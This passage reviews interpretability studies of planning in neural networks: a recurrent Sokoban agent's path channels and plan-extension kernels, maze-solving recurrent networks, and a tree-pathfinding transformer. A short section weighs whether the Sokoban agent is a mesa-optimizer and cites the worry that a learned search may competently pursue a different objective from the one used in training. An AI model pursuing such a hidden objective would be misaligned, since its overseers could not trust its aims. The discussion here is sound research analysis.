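Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and found a similar gain of 4.7 per cent from six waiting moves. Waiting helped most on levels with long solutions. It also helped where pushing a box onto a target early is a mistake. On levels that the agent solved only after waiting, it placed its first box about four moves too soon when it did not wait. The benefit did not correlate with the number of squares or positions that an A* search would have to expand,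 so what makes a level hard for the network differs from what makes it hard for A*.

The agent also gains time by sometimes walking in a circle, returning to where it was without touching a box, even though every move reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 of these cycles on levels of medium difficulty. Most began in the first five moves, when a wrong push can do the most damage. Making the agent wait for six moves at the start removed about three quarters of these early cycles.

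In another test, the researchers replaced each cycle with the same number of waiting moves. In at least 60 per cent of levels, the agent then made the same moves for the next 30 steps as it would have after the cycle. The cycles evidently mattered only for the time they took. Their network without memory almost never moved in cycles, because it would have repeated them forever.

The agent may pace because training favoured harmless moves whenever the hidden state did not yet clearly indicate a good push. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the agent knows it needs to think. A linear probe for whether the agent was currently pacing also performed poorly, and Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the network does not represent whether it is pacing.

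### Why behaviour cannot settle the question

A rule of thumb can also benefit from extra time. Suppose a network marks an open square as useless if all but one of its neighbours are walls or already marked, but never marks the start or the goal. Each pass extends the marks one square further out of every dead end. In a maze without loops, only the route from start to goal remains unmarked after enough passes. This network would need more time for longer dead ends and would work in mazes it had never seen, but it would never compare two routes or predict the result of a move.

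Taufeeque and colleagues could not rule out such multi-step rules in the Sokoban agent. They found what they describe as weak evidence against one kind, in which performance depends on how far information can travel across the board. Their memoryless network can use information from a much larger area in one pass than the DRC can, but it plays worse.

The problem did not trouble Guez and colleagues, because they doubted that planning should be defined by an agent's inner workings. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly. Perhaps it should not if the goal is to predict what an agent will do on familiar levels, but someone who wants to read or change the agent's intended route has to know whether the network contains one.

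Bush and colleagues therefore proposed defining planning by what happens inside the agent. Under their definition, an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The usual definition in reinforcement learning also requires an explicit model of the world, but theirs allows the agent to predict consequences in any way.

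### Two facts about every square

If a network plans, its activations should contain information about what it is going to do. Bush and colleagues guessed that a DRC would store this square by square, as its memory is laid out like the board, and they looked for two facts:

- the agent approach direction, which is the side from which the agent will next step onto a square, or "never";
- the box push direction, which is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a square, or "never".

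In the 17-move solution above, the box push direction is "down" at (3,2), "up" at (3,3), "right" at (6,2) and "never" everywhere else. Once the agent pushes the first box down, the value at (3,2) changes to "right", because the next push off that square is the final one. The researchers could fill in these values only after the game had ended, because they depend on what the agent does later, so a probe that recovers them at the start is predicting the agent's later actions.

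The study's agent, a DRC(3,3), solved 97.3 per cent of new levels. "Never" is the right answer for most squares, so a probe could be right most of the time by always giving it. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the squares with a given answer and is usually right when it gives that answer.

Probes that predicted box pushes from the 32 activations of a single square in the second layer had an average F1 of 0.92 over the four directions. Probes on the square's raw contents averaged 0.08. When the eight surrounding squares were included, the probes on raw contents rose to 0.41, while those on activations rose only to 0.93, so the network seems to keep the information about each square at that square. Probes for the agent's own path did somewhat worse, averaging 0.82 in the same layer.

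They also tested whether the agent stores its plan in a more obvious way, as a list of moves such as "left, left, up". Probes with access to a whole layer predicted the agent's action one to ten moves ahead only slightly better than probes on the raw board. If that is right, the plan resembles a map with arrows showing the route for each box, though the arrows don't always show which route the agent will follow first.

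### How the plan takes shape

Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board after each tick. The arrows tended to form chains between boxes and targets. Some chains grew forwards from a box, others grew backwards from a target, and several could grow in the same tick. The researchers compare this to bidirectional search, which saves work by searching from both ends until the two searches meet. On this reading, the network would be extending many routes at once, whereas A* expands one node at a time.

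To test whether the arrows improve with time, they made the agent wait for five moves in each of 1,000 games. This gave the network 15 extra ticks, and they applied the probes after each tick. The F1 score rose over the 15 ticks for both facts in all three layers, so the decoded arrows increasingly matched what the agent later did.

A further test used levels like the one above, with corridors of different lengths. By default, the agent tended to push the near box straight onto its target, which closed the corridor. To solve at least half the levels, it needed no waiting moves when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. That is roughly one more waiting move for every four squares, or a little over one square per tick. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, a chain of arrows grows back from the far end, and the first push changes once the chain reaches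 the entrance. Pure habit would not explain why longer corridors need more waiting moves, although a rule that spreads from square to square might.

Other examples are relevant to whether the network evaluates its plans. In one level, the arrows first showed a box being pushed into a corridor, which would have blocked it for the agent. A longer route soon replaced them. In another, chains of arrows led from two boxes to the same target until one chain changed to a different target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route during a game, the arrows changed to a route around it. When they removed a wall and opened a shortcut, the arrows changed in three of the five examples and stayed on the longer route in the other two. Rerunning A* on the new board would have found the shortcut every time.

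The network produced routes even on boards with the agent removed, where nothing could push the boxes. In some of these cases, the arrows marking the routes later disappeared, and nobody has explained why.

All of these levels were made by hand so that the arrows would be easy to follow, and the researchers chose which examples to show. They do not report how often the network corrects a bad route in ordinary levels.

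### Making the agent take the long way round

A probe could read a plan that the network never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore used the probes' own weights to change the plan. A probe's score for an answer k at a square is w_k · g, where g is the list of 32 activations at that square and w_k is the probe's list of weights for k. To write the answer k onto the square, they replaced g with

g′ = g + w_k

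The score for k then rises by w_k · w_k, which is always positive.

The researchers designed 25 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, then rotated and reflected them to make 200. Another 200 levels offered a short and a long route for one box. Without intervention, the agent always took the shorter option. At every move, the intervention wrote the vector for "never" into the agent's representation of the squares on the short route. It also wrote the vector for an arrow into the representation of the first square of the long route, until the agent or the box had taken it. The researchers counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the tests with random vectors of similar length.

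| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors clearly have an effect that random ones do not, most of all in the third layer. But the random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their results for the agent's path varied widely, with a standard deviation larger than the average in the second and third layers. The levels offer only two routes, so a vector may succeed just by disrupting the short one. This makes the first-layer result for boxes the least convincing.

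When Bush and colleagues added arrows to the long route without marking the short route "never", the intervention succeeded less often, and the drop was far larger for the agent's path than for the boxes' paths. They suggest that the network finds its own path largely by avoiding certain squares, whereas arrows matter more when it plans routes for boxes.

A different set of 200 corridor levels provides a stricter test. The agent solved none of them without waiting, but it solved most of them with extra time. In one version of the test, the researchers wrote a single arrow at the corridor entrance to indicate that the agent would later step inside, but wrote nothing about the box. When they wrote the arrow in the second layer at the right strength, the agent often pushed the box out of the way and solved the level without waiting. It changed an earlier move to fit a later one, which is much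 closer to what one would expect of a plan than just following the arrow.

As described earlier, Taufeeque and colleagues could redirect boxes in ordinary levels far more often than the agent itself, which they redirected in about a fifth of cases at best. The success rates above 90 per cent in the table are probably so much higher because those levels leave the agent a free choice of path, while in ordinary play the planned box movements usually determine where it has to walk. Similarly, when Taufeeque and colleagues used a level with two equally good paths to one box, intervening on the agent's direction at the first move was enough to commit it to either path.

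### When the plans appear, and in which networks

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every million moves for the first 50 million of its 250 million training moves. They trained new probes for each copy and also counted how many more levels it solved when it first waited for five moves. The representations developed mostly in this early period, and copies with more readable plans gained more from waiting. We would expect this if the plans are why extra time helps, but it is not strong evidence on its own, because many things improve together early in training.

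In the agent that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, the benefit of waiting rose steeply over the first 70 million training steps. It then kept rising for hard levels but shrank for medium ones. The researchers suggest that the agent had learned better rules of thumb for the medium levels and so needed to plan less. The same network may therefore use both planning and rules of thumb, in proportions that change with training.

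The grid-shaped memory of a DRC makes arrows unusually easy to store, so Bush and colleagues also looked at a residual network with 24 blocks of layers and no memory between moves. Its plans improved from layer to layer rather than from tick to tick. Probes for box pushes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's path up to about the sixteenth, as if the network planned the box pushes first and then its own route. In two of the four levels shown, it had a workable plan by the tenth block. Interventions in the first block were very successful, although the probes there were less accurate than later ones and the researchers had to multiply the vectors by four.

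The evidence from Mini PacMan is weaker. In this game, the agent has to eat all the food in a maze while ghosts use A* to chase it. Probes for the agent approach direction found little. After some experimenting, the researchers got better results by probing only for the next 16 moves, and the decoded squares often formed a path to a nearby object, such as a pill that makes the ghosts edible. They suspect that even this target only roughly matches what the network represents. They call the results very preliminary and report no interventions, so for this game nobody has shown that the agent uses the path.

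### A plan, but perhaps not a search

The first and third of the three conditions have good support in Sokoban. The network represents what it is going to do, and changing this representation changes what it does. The case for the second condition, that the agent evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences, depends mostly on the examples in which better arrows replaced bad ones.

Some experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues also suggest that the agent plans. They could not get it to push a box against a wall from which the box could never reach a target. On an almost empty board, they forced the agent along a roundabout route for four moves, and as soon as they stopped, it switched to a route with fewer turns. The network therefore does more than store a route and follow it. But a rule against obviously fatal pushes, combined with one favouring straight lines, might produce both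 results.

Their paper also distinguishes planning from search, a distinction that Bush and colleagues' definition partly blurs. A plan is a series of intended actions, while a search algorithm considers many plans, evaluates each by its predicted outcome and picks the best. A* does this by comparing the f values of all open routes. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for similar values in the agent. They could read its estimate of its total future reward from its activations almost perfectly, but they found no separate values for competing routes and no two complete plans at the same time. They concluded that their probes gave "very little evidence in favor of *search*, but conclusive evidence for a causal *plan*". Their case for search relied on the agent's behaviour and has the weaknesses described above.

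Bush and colleagues are more confident that the agent searches, but their account of the algorithm comes from watching arrows appear and disappear. It doesn't explain what makes a chain grow by one square, what stops it at a wall, or how one chain displaces another. Answering these questions requires studying the kernels that write the arrows, because a probe detects only the result of a computation, not its steps.

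## The planning algorithm found in the Sokoban agent's weights

In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues used the kernels that write the arrows to reconstruct part of the agent's algorithm. A revised version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. The agent is the DRC(3,3) network, which has 1.28 million parameters and which several of the same researchers had trained and probed earlier.

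### The channels that hold the plan

The researchers inspected the network's 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and sorted them by what a high activation on a square indicates.

| Group | Channels | What the channels indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The agent will push a box off this square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction |
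| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of two or more of these directions |
| Grid next action | 4 | The agent's next move, marked on its own square |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The agent's next move, marked on every square |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, in some cases also boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The table simplifies the 59 path channels, which consist of the box, agent and combined channels. Many are shifted one or two squares relative to the board, and some signal a move with a strongly negative value. To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from the contents of the board and the agent's later moves. For box-movement channels, the predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.66 on average, compared with 0.21 for predictions from the board alone. The labels therefore capture some, but not all, of what the channels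 carry.

Some squares need two arrows, such as (3,2) in the 17-move solution above, where the agent pushes a box down and later right. The network has separate short-term and long-term channels for such cases. In the squares studied, the agent first pushes a box right and later pushes one down. Before the first push, the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel, while a long-term "down" channel stores the later push. Once the agent has pushed right, the suppression ends and the stored value passes into the short-term "down" channel.

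Short-term channels are accurate for about the next ten moves, and long-term channels extend this to about 50. The channels scored above 0.95 on AUC, which is the probability that a channel gives a higher value to a randomly chosen case where the move occurs than to one where it does not.

The box's path also determines where the agent must stand. To push a box down, the agent has to be on the square above it, and one kernel copies the "box down" arrows one square up into an "agent down" channel. The agent channels then extend this path back to the agent's current position. The grid next-action channels pick out the arrow on the agent's square, the pooled channels spread it over the whole board, and the policy head turns it into a move. After the move, kernels that detect the agent and boxes in their new positions add activations of the opposite sign, which erase the arrow the agent just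 followed.

### How a path grows

The first pieces of a path come from the encoder, the part of the network that processes the picture of the board. It has two convolutions with 4×4 kernels and no non-linear function, so the researchers could merge them with the 3×3 kernels of the next layer into single 9×9 kernels. These link the colours in the picture directly to the path channels. In a "right" channel, a box typically activates squares to its right and a target activates squares to its left, so the network starts path segments from both the box and the target.

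Plan extension kernels lengthen the segments. Suppose a "right" channel is active at (3,2), meaning the agent will push a box right from there. The box will land on (4,2), so one kernel adds activation to the same channel there, as if the box would keep going. Another kernel works backwards. If the channel is active at (4,2), the box may have arrived from (3,2), so the kernel adds activation at (3,2).

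Turns require kernels that connect two channels. A kernel from "down" to "right" needs two positive weights, one for the square above and one for the square to the right:

- If a box moves down off (2,4), it lands on (2,5) and could go right from there. The weight for the square above therefore activates "right" at (2,5).
- If a box moves down off (5,2), it could have arrived there through a push to the right from (4,2). The weight for the square to the right therefore activates "right" at (4,2).

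Together, these kernels encode where each push takes a box, which is why the researchers call them a transition model. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a segment turns mainly when it can no longer grow straight ahead.

By themselves, the kernels would extend a path through walls and past the target. The encoder and the entity channels prevent this by adding negative values that cancel the activation spreading to those squares.

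The clean pattern appears in the average of many kernels. Most of the individual kernels shown between "box down" channels do not have it. The network sums the contributions of many kernels, so the average may be what matters, but someone who examined the kernels one by one could easily miss the mechanism.

### One box with two equally good routes

Taufeeque and colleagues designed a level in which a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. The smaller board below has the same structure. A is the agent, B is the box and T is the target.

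```
        x=1   2   3   4   5
y=1      A    .   .   .   .
y=2      .    B   .   .   .
y=3      .    .   #   #   .
y=4      .    .   #   #   .
y=5      .    .   .   .   T
```

Both routes take six pushes. The first has "down" arrows at (2,2), (2,3) and (2,4), then "right" arrows at (2,5), (3,5) and (4,5). The second has "right" arrows at (2,2), (3,2) and (4,2), then "down" arrows at (5,2), (5,3) and (5,4). The routes conflict only at (2,2), where the box has to go either down or right.

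The network's activations in the researchers' level developed as follows. Each move takes three ticks, so tick 4 is the first after the agent's first move.

| Tick | What happens in the "down" and "right" channels |
|---|---|
| 2 | Parts of both routes are visible, thanks to the encoder. On the box's square, "down" and "right" are about equally strong. |
| 3 to 5 | Straight kernels lengthen the segments from the box and the target. Turn kernels extend them round corners. |
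| 6 | "Down" prevails over "right" on the box's square. |
| 7 and 8 | The kernels continue to extend the plan, which stops at the target and at obstacles. |

On the small board, the forward kernel would extend "down" from (2,3) to (2,4), while the backward kernel would extend "right" from (4,5) to (3,5) and (2,5). The turn kernel would join the two segments at the corner. The other route would grow in the same way along the top and down the right side.

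A winner-takes-all mechanism decides between the two arrows at (2,2). Each short-term box channel strengthens itself and suppresses the channels for other directions on the same square. As an example with invented weights, suppose "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.50, and in each round the new value is twice the channel's own value minus the other's, within limits of 0 and 1. The values become 0.54 and 0.48, then 0.60 and 0.42, then 0.78 and 0.24, and finally 1 and 0. The network works on the same principle, and it breaks the tie in favor of "down" because "down" happens to strengthen itself slightly more than "right" does.

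When the researchers tested this account by setting the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes remained active. The suppression does not apply to long-term channels, which would otherwise lose the arrows they hold for later.

### How the network abandons a dead end

An extension kernel carries negative values as readily as positive ones, so the same weights that build a path can also remove it.

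Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrate this on a 20×20 level. A segment grew backwards from the target to a junction, where it could go straight up or turn. It went up because the weights for continuing straight are larger, reached a wall, turned, and ran into a second wall. The activation at that wall became strongly negative. Because the segment had grown backwards, the forward kernels carried the negative value back along it, square by square, and weakened the arrow at the junction until the alternative could take over. The new segment then met the one growing from the box, completing the route.

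When the researchers forced the activations near the second wall to be positive, the network kept the segment and planned a route straight through the wall. They had predicted this from the mechanism, much as someone who understands A* can predict the result of editing it.

### How much of the behaviour this explains

The researchers erased the memory of earlier moves in different groups of channels to find out where the network stores its plan. Erasing it in all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. The difference in group size does not explain the gap, because erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

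They also tried to change the agent's next move by editing the activations of selected channels. The table compares the results, over 10,000 moves, with those from the earlier probes.

| What the researchers edited | Success in changing the next move |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
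| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Along the box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Along the agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

The next-action channels are almost the network's output, so their scores are unsurprising. The comparison between path channels and probes is more informative. Editing the path channels worked only slightly better than using the probe for boxes, but it worked more than twice as often as the probe for the agent's own movements.

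A likely reason is that probes are trained only to predict. Suppose one channel determines the next move and another follows it, and both have a value of 1 when the agent is about to go right. A probe that gives each channel a weight of one half predicts the move perfectly, but adding those weights to the activations raises the channel that determines the move by only half a unit, and the rest of the change has no effect. Taufeeque and colleagues had trained their probes to predict moves far ahead, and these probes combined information from many path channels, whereas the next move depends on the short-term ones. The winner-takes-all mechanism may also undo an edit that strengthens one direction without weakening its rivals.

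Even edits to the right channels changed the agent's path only about half the time, partly because the researchers included moves in which the agent was pushing a box.

The mechanism also seems to recur across training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues trained the same architecture four more times from different random starting points and labelled the channels automatically. The labelling was imperfect, with an F1 score of 73.7 per cent for box and agent channels, but it found 28 to 36 of these channels in each new network. All four networks had short- and long-term channels and the forward and backward extension kernels, and most showed the winner-takes-all pattern clearly. In the original network, this pattern was complete after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Before that, the weights between path channels were close to zero.

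These networks all have a grid-shaped memory and three layers, which may favour this solution. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applies Bush and colleagues' probes for the agent's path to larger recurrent Sokoban networks with one to eight layers. A two-layer network's plan was at first less complete than a deeper network's, but it caught up over the next few moves, and the two networks solved almost the same share of levels. Plans can therefore develop over several moves in networks of other depths, although the probes do not show whether similar kernels build them.

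The explanation is based on the agent's weights, which are the same for every input, so it applies more widely than an experiment on particular boards. It is still incomplete and far from a proof like the one for A*. Nobody knows what 21 of the channels do, and some of them seem to matter on difficult levels. The researchers also largely ignored the cell state, one of the two sets of activations that each layer carries forward, although replacing it with its average at the start of every move lowered the solve rate by 21 per cent. They cannot explain when the agent switches from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

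### The learned algorithm and A*

An A* program for Sokoban would treat each arrangement of the agent and all the boxes as one node. The agent trained on boards with four boxes and an 8×8 playing area. With no internal walls, four boxes can be placed on the 64 squares in 635,376 ways, each leaving 60 squares for the agent, which makes about 38 million nodes. The graph for a single box has only 64 nodes, one for each square.

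The network's solution resembles the smaller problem, in that it plans for each box separately and has no representation of the whole arrangement. The arrows for all the boxes share the same channels. This saves much computation, but it does not explain how the network handles one box blocking another. In the small level with the corridor, for example, an A* search over whole arrangements would find, by applying the rules, that the near box must not go straight to its target. The network sometimes avoids this mistake too, but the extension kernels alone do not account for how it does so.

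Most parts of A* have at best a rough counterpart in the network.

| Part of A* | Nearest counterpart in the Sokoban network |
|---|---|
| Graph | Signals for walls, boxes and targets, and extension kernels that encode where each push leads |
| Pointers along the route | Path channels, which hold arrows on the squares |
| Cost so far, g | None: the strength of an arrow does not record the length of the path |
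| Estimated remaining cost, h | No explicit estimate, but segments tend to grow towards boxes and targets |
| List of open nodes | None: all segments can grow at the same time |
| Choice of the smallest f | Competition between directions on each square |
| Stopping rule | None: the agent moves after three ticks, whether or not the plan is complete |

The tendency to grow towards boxes and targets appears only when the box and its target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart, and the researchers do not know what causes it.

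Taufeeque and colleagues compare the strength of an arrow to a value function, which in a planning algorithm estimates how good a position or plan is. An arrow becomes stronger when its segment connects to other strong segments and weaker when negative values arrive from an obstacle, and its strength determines which direction wins. A* computes f once for each route it finds to a square and stores it as a separate number, whereas in the network the same activation serves as both arrow and value and keeps changing as neighbouring squares influence one another. The network also has no single number for a complete plan. Each of its three layers has its own copy of the plan, with its own strengths, and passes activations to the next, which allows the network to look further ahead in a given number of ticks.

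The difference matters most for path length. The path channels do not record length, even though the agent loses 0.1 in reward with every move. The network usually picks the shorter route because that route needs fewer extensions to complete, so its segments connect first and the winner-takes-all mechanism then suppresses the alternative.

In one case, the researchers got the agent to take the longer of two paths, as we would expect if the choice depends on which path connects first. A* would compare their lengths and return the shorter path regardless of which it found first. The kernels also suggest that the agent could choose a longer route with few turns over a shorter one with many, because activation passes less strongly around corners than along straight lines.

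### Why plans fade on large boards

The agent trained only on 10×10 boards (including the outer walls), where paths are fairly short. On larger boards, the activations weaken as a segment grows, and the network can't extend a plan beyond 10 to 15 squares. The agent solves a zigzag level up to 15×15 but fails on larger versions. It solves the level with the dead end at 20×20, but not at 30×30 or 40×40.

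Fading activations appeared to be the cause, so Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2. The altered network solved zigzag levels up to 25×25 and the dead-end level at 40×40 without further training. The main text of their paper gives the factor for the 40×40 level as 1.4, but the appendix with the detailed results gives 1.2 and shows a network scaled by 1.4 stuck in a loop.

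A simplified calculation shows why the factor matters. If each extension passes on 80 per cent of the activation, only 3.5 per cent remains after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the share passed on to 96 per cent per square, which leaves 54 per cent after 15. With a factor of 1.4, the share is 112 per cent, so the activation grows with distance until the network's non-linear functions limit it. Bad segments then become hard to remove. The researchers observed something similar at 1.4, where backtracking failed and activations elsewhere on the board became chaotic.

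The repair supports their diagnosis, but it changed more than the extension kernels. They scaled all the kernels that process the hidden state, including those between unlabeled channels. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well, so other parts of the network must also help maintain a long plan. The repaired network still fails on much larger boards.

The policy head has a fixed number of inputs and cannot accept a larger board, so the researchers replaced it with a 135-parameter probe that reads the next action from the last layer. On ordinary boards, this probe agrees with the original policy head only 77.9 per cent of the time. The network therefore succeeded at 40×40 with its original planning layers but a new and rather crude output stage.

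### Whether the agent is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and claim that the agent is a mesa-optimizer. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Training is an optimizer because it searches for weights that do well on an objective such as reward. If it produces a network that runs its own search, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and its search may have a different objective from the one used in training.

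They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the search for a good shape.

The team had already called the agent a mesa-optimizer in an earlier blog post, *Pacing Outside the Box*, mostly because it solved more levels when it had extra time to compute. One reader asked how they knew that the network used this time to search, rather than to extract more complex features from the board, as a deeper network would. The evidence at the time could not show which it was doing.

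The kernels provide a much better answer because they extend possible paths according to the effects of moves, remove paths that hit a wall, and choose between rival routes. In the level with two equally good routes, both were present before one suppressed the other, whereas the team's earlier study with probes had found no sign of two complete plans at once. Each step is still a convolution, so the reader's description is also true, but a search can consist of convolutions just as A* consists of additions and comparisons. However, the network compares directions on individual squares and never scores whole plans, so someone who requires a search to evaluate complete alternatives could reasonably say that this does not qualify.

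The case for an explicit objective is less convincing. Taufeeque and colleagues point to the value function in the path channels, which they note differs from the training reward because it ignores the penalty for each move. They consider this difference harmless. But the strength of an arrow reflects how well a path connects boxes to targets and avoids obstacles, and no part of the network is known to represent the aim of having every box on a target. That aim may exist only in how the kernels work together. If so, the agent would be more like the bottle cap in this respect.

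One could reply that the entity channels mark the targets and the kernels build paths from them, much as A* searches for whatever square its goal variable contains. A good test would be to write a false target into those channels and see whether the network builds a complete new plan and pushes a box there. Even a positive result would show only that people can change where the boxes should go, not that they can give the agent a different kind of goal.

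The researchers' wording varies. In the original paper, they present the agent as proof that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. In the abstract of the revised version, they refer to a "planning-like algorithm" and say that the kernels represent part of a transition model. In the slides for the 2026 conference, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say the path channels contain "sort of a value function", but still describe the agent as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. The agent nearly meets the slides' definition of search, which is much the same as the one in the team's earlier paper. Unlike the 2019 definition, this definition does not require the system to represent its objective explicitly.

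*A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends*, a post about an earlier project at FAR.AI, which also produced the Sokoban work, calls a small maze-solving network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points. The post also says the network's range of goals is too narrow to reveal much about more capable systems. The Sokoban agent handles a harder task, but its goals are nearly as narrow, since it can only plan to move boxes to targets.

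A commenter on *Pacing Outside the Box* also doubted that the agent would behave as a utility maximizer, a system that consistently chooses whatever best serves its goal. The results on large boards partly support this doubt, because the agent's plans fade when the board is too big. Hubinger and colleagues worry about a different failure, in which a system competently pursues the wrong objective in new situations. They assume that a system with an internal search will have a coherent objective, but acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

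## Other networks, other pathfinding algorithms

When Taufeeque and colleagues retrained their Sokoban network from new random weights, they found similar kernels each time. An explanation of one network can therefore apply to others with the same architecture and task. But researchers studying other kinds of network on similar problems found quite different methods, such as removing dead ends, climbing a tree from the goal, and merging sets of reachable places. Most of these studies also used different mazes or graphs, so it is often unclear whether the architecture or the data accounts for the difference.

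### Solving larger mazes by running longer

Some networks solve a maze all at once instead of moving through it. They receive a picture of the maze with the start and goal marked, and they return a picture with the route in white. To do this, they run a block of convolutional layers many times with the same weights, each time giving it its own previous output and the original picture.

Longer corridors take more iterations, but every iteration uses the same weights, so people can train such a network on small mazes and run it for longer on large ones. This works only if the block has learned a step that stays correct however many times it runs, as the steps of A* do.

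*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) tested two such networks from earlier research. Both have 0.78 million parameters and learned from the same 50,000 mazes of 9×9 squares. DT-Net runs for a chosen number of iterations. PI-Net looks for a fixed point, a state that another iteration would leave unchanged.

Both networks solved every 9×9 test maze. With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net also solved all 100 test mazes at each size up to 99×99. PI-Net was nearly perfect on the smaller sizes but got worse above 59×59.

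Two other changes reduced accuracy far more. In the training mazes, the start was always in a dead end, with a single open neighbour. When Knutson and colleagues allowed it to have several, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell to 72 per cent for DT-Net and 94 per cent for PI-Net, and more iterations did not restore it. The training mazes also had no loops. When the researchers opened walls to create loops, the accuracy of both networks dropped sharply, and running them for more than 30 iterations made no difference.

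DT-Net's mistakes on mazes with loops resemble those of dead-end filling, which suggests that it works in a similar way. Dead-end filling closes off dead ends square by square until, in a maze without loops, only the route is left. But in the 5×5 grid used earlier, each of the 22 open squares has at least two open neighbours, so dead-end filling would block nothing and return all 22 squares as the route.

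Across 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, DT-Net gave the same answer as dead-end filling 98.8 per cent of the time, including when that answer was wrong. The match does not hold when the start has several neighbours, a case that dead-end filling handles without difficulty. Knutson and colleagues also did not change the network's activations to test whether it uses dead-end filling, so the evidence is only behavioural.

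They suggest that the failure on loops may be a case of goal misgeneralization. In a maze without loops, filling dead ends and finding the shortest route produce the same picture, so training could not favour one over the other, just as it could not distinguish going to the cheese from going to the corner. PI-Net had the same training data and made similar mistakes, but it often left gaps in the path, and its answers seldom exactly matched those of dead-end filling.

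DT-Net's internal state usually does not settle, even when the network solves the maze. In all 100 of the 39×39 mazes, its state ended up alternating between two points, although the answers were correct. PI-Net's state always settled, yet PI-Net was less accurate on large mazes. These results conflict with a common explanation for the success of such networks on large mazes, which is that their state settles once it contains the solution. They also mean that a program that stops DT-Net only when its state no longer changes could run forever.

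Knutson and colleagues also trained new networks on mazes with loops. Opening each wall with just a 1 per cent probability greatly improved DT-Net's overall accuracy. But as they added more loops, the networks became worse at solving mazes larger than those in training. The researchers could not work out what algorithm, if any, the new networks had learned.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, such as the names of nodes in a graph, instead of sliding kernels across a grid. It holds a list of activations at each position in the sequence, and attention moves information between positions. Each attention head uses the activations at every position to compute three shorter lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the head multiplies that position's query entry by entry with the key at each position and adds up the products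 to get a score for each key. It turns these scores into weights that sum to 1 and adds the weighted average of the values to the activations at the position being updated. If a query represents "the edge that ends at node 7", the head can fetch information from wherever that edge appears in the sequence. Attention can cover a long distance in one layer, where a convolution would need many. But the fixed number of layers limits how many lookups the network can perform one after another before it has to produce a token.

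In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a small transformer to find paths in trees with 16 nodes. The network has 1.2 million parameters and six layers, each with one attention head. It receives a tree's edges, its root and a goal at the tip of a branch, and has to write out the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it gave the whole path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

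The researchers found that it works backwards:

1. The first layer copies the upper node of each edge to the position of the lower node, so that the whole edge is available in one place. It also copies the goal to the last position in the sequence.
2. In each later layer, the head looks up the edge that leads down to the current node and fetches the node above. Brinkmann and colleagues call this a deduction head.
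3. The network repeats this until it knows which child of the current node leads to the goal.

Suppose the path is A, B, C, G and the network has written only A. The second layer finds C above G, the third finds B above C, and the fourth finds A above B. The next token is therefore B. The network doesn't need to compare routes, because every node in a tree has only one node above it.

With six layers, the network can climb at most five edges. For longer paths, it also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores the resulting pieces of path at positions whose tokens it no longer needs, which the researchers call register tokens, and joins overlapping pieces at the end. If this is not enough, it uses a rule of thumb that favours children of the current node that have children of their own.

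Brinkmann and colleagues tested most of this account causally. They replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. The swap should do no harm if the head only fetches that node, and the network kept almost all of its performance on paths of up to five edges. Replacing the activations of the register tokens had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little on paths of five, and a substantial effect on longer ones. Their evidence for the rule of thumb came from probes and from reading the weights. Their analysis covers only inputs that list the edges from the tips to the root, although the network trained on edges in random order.

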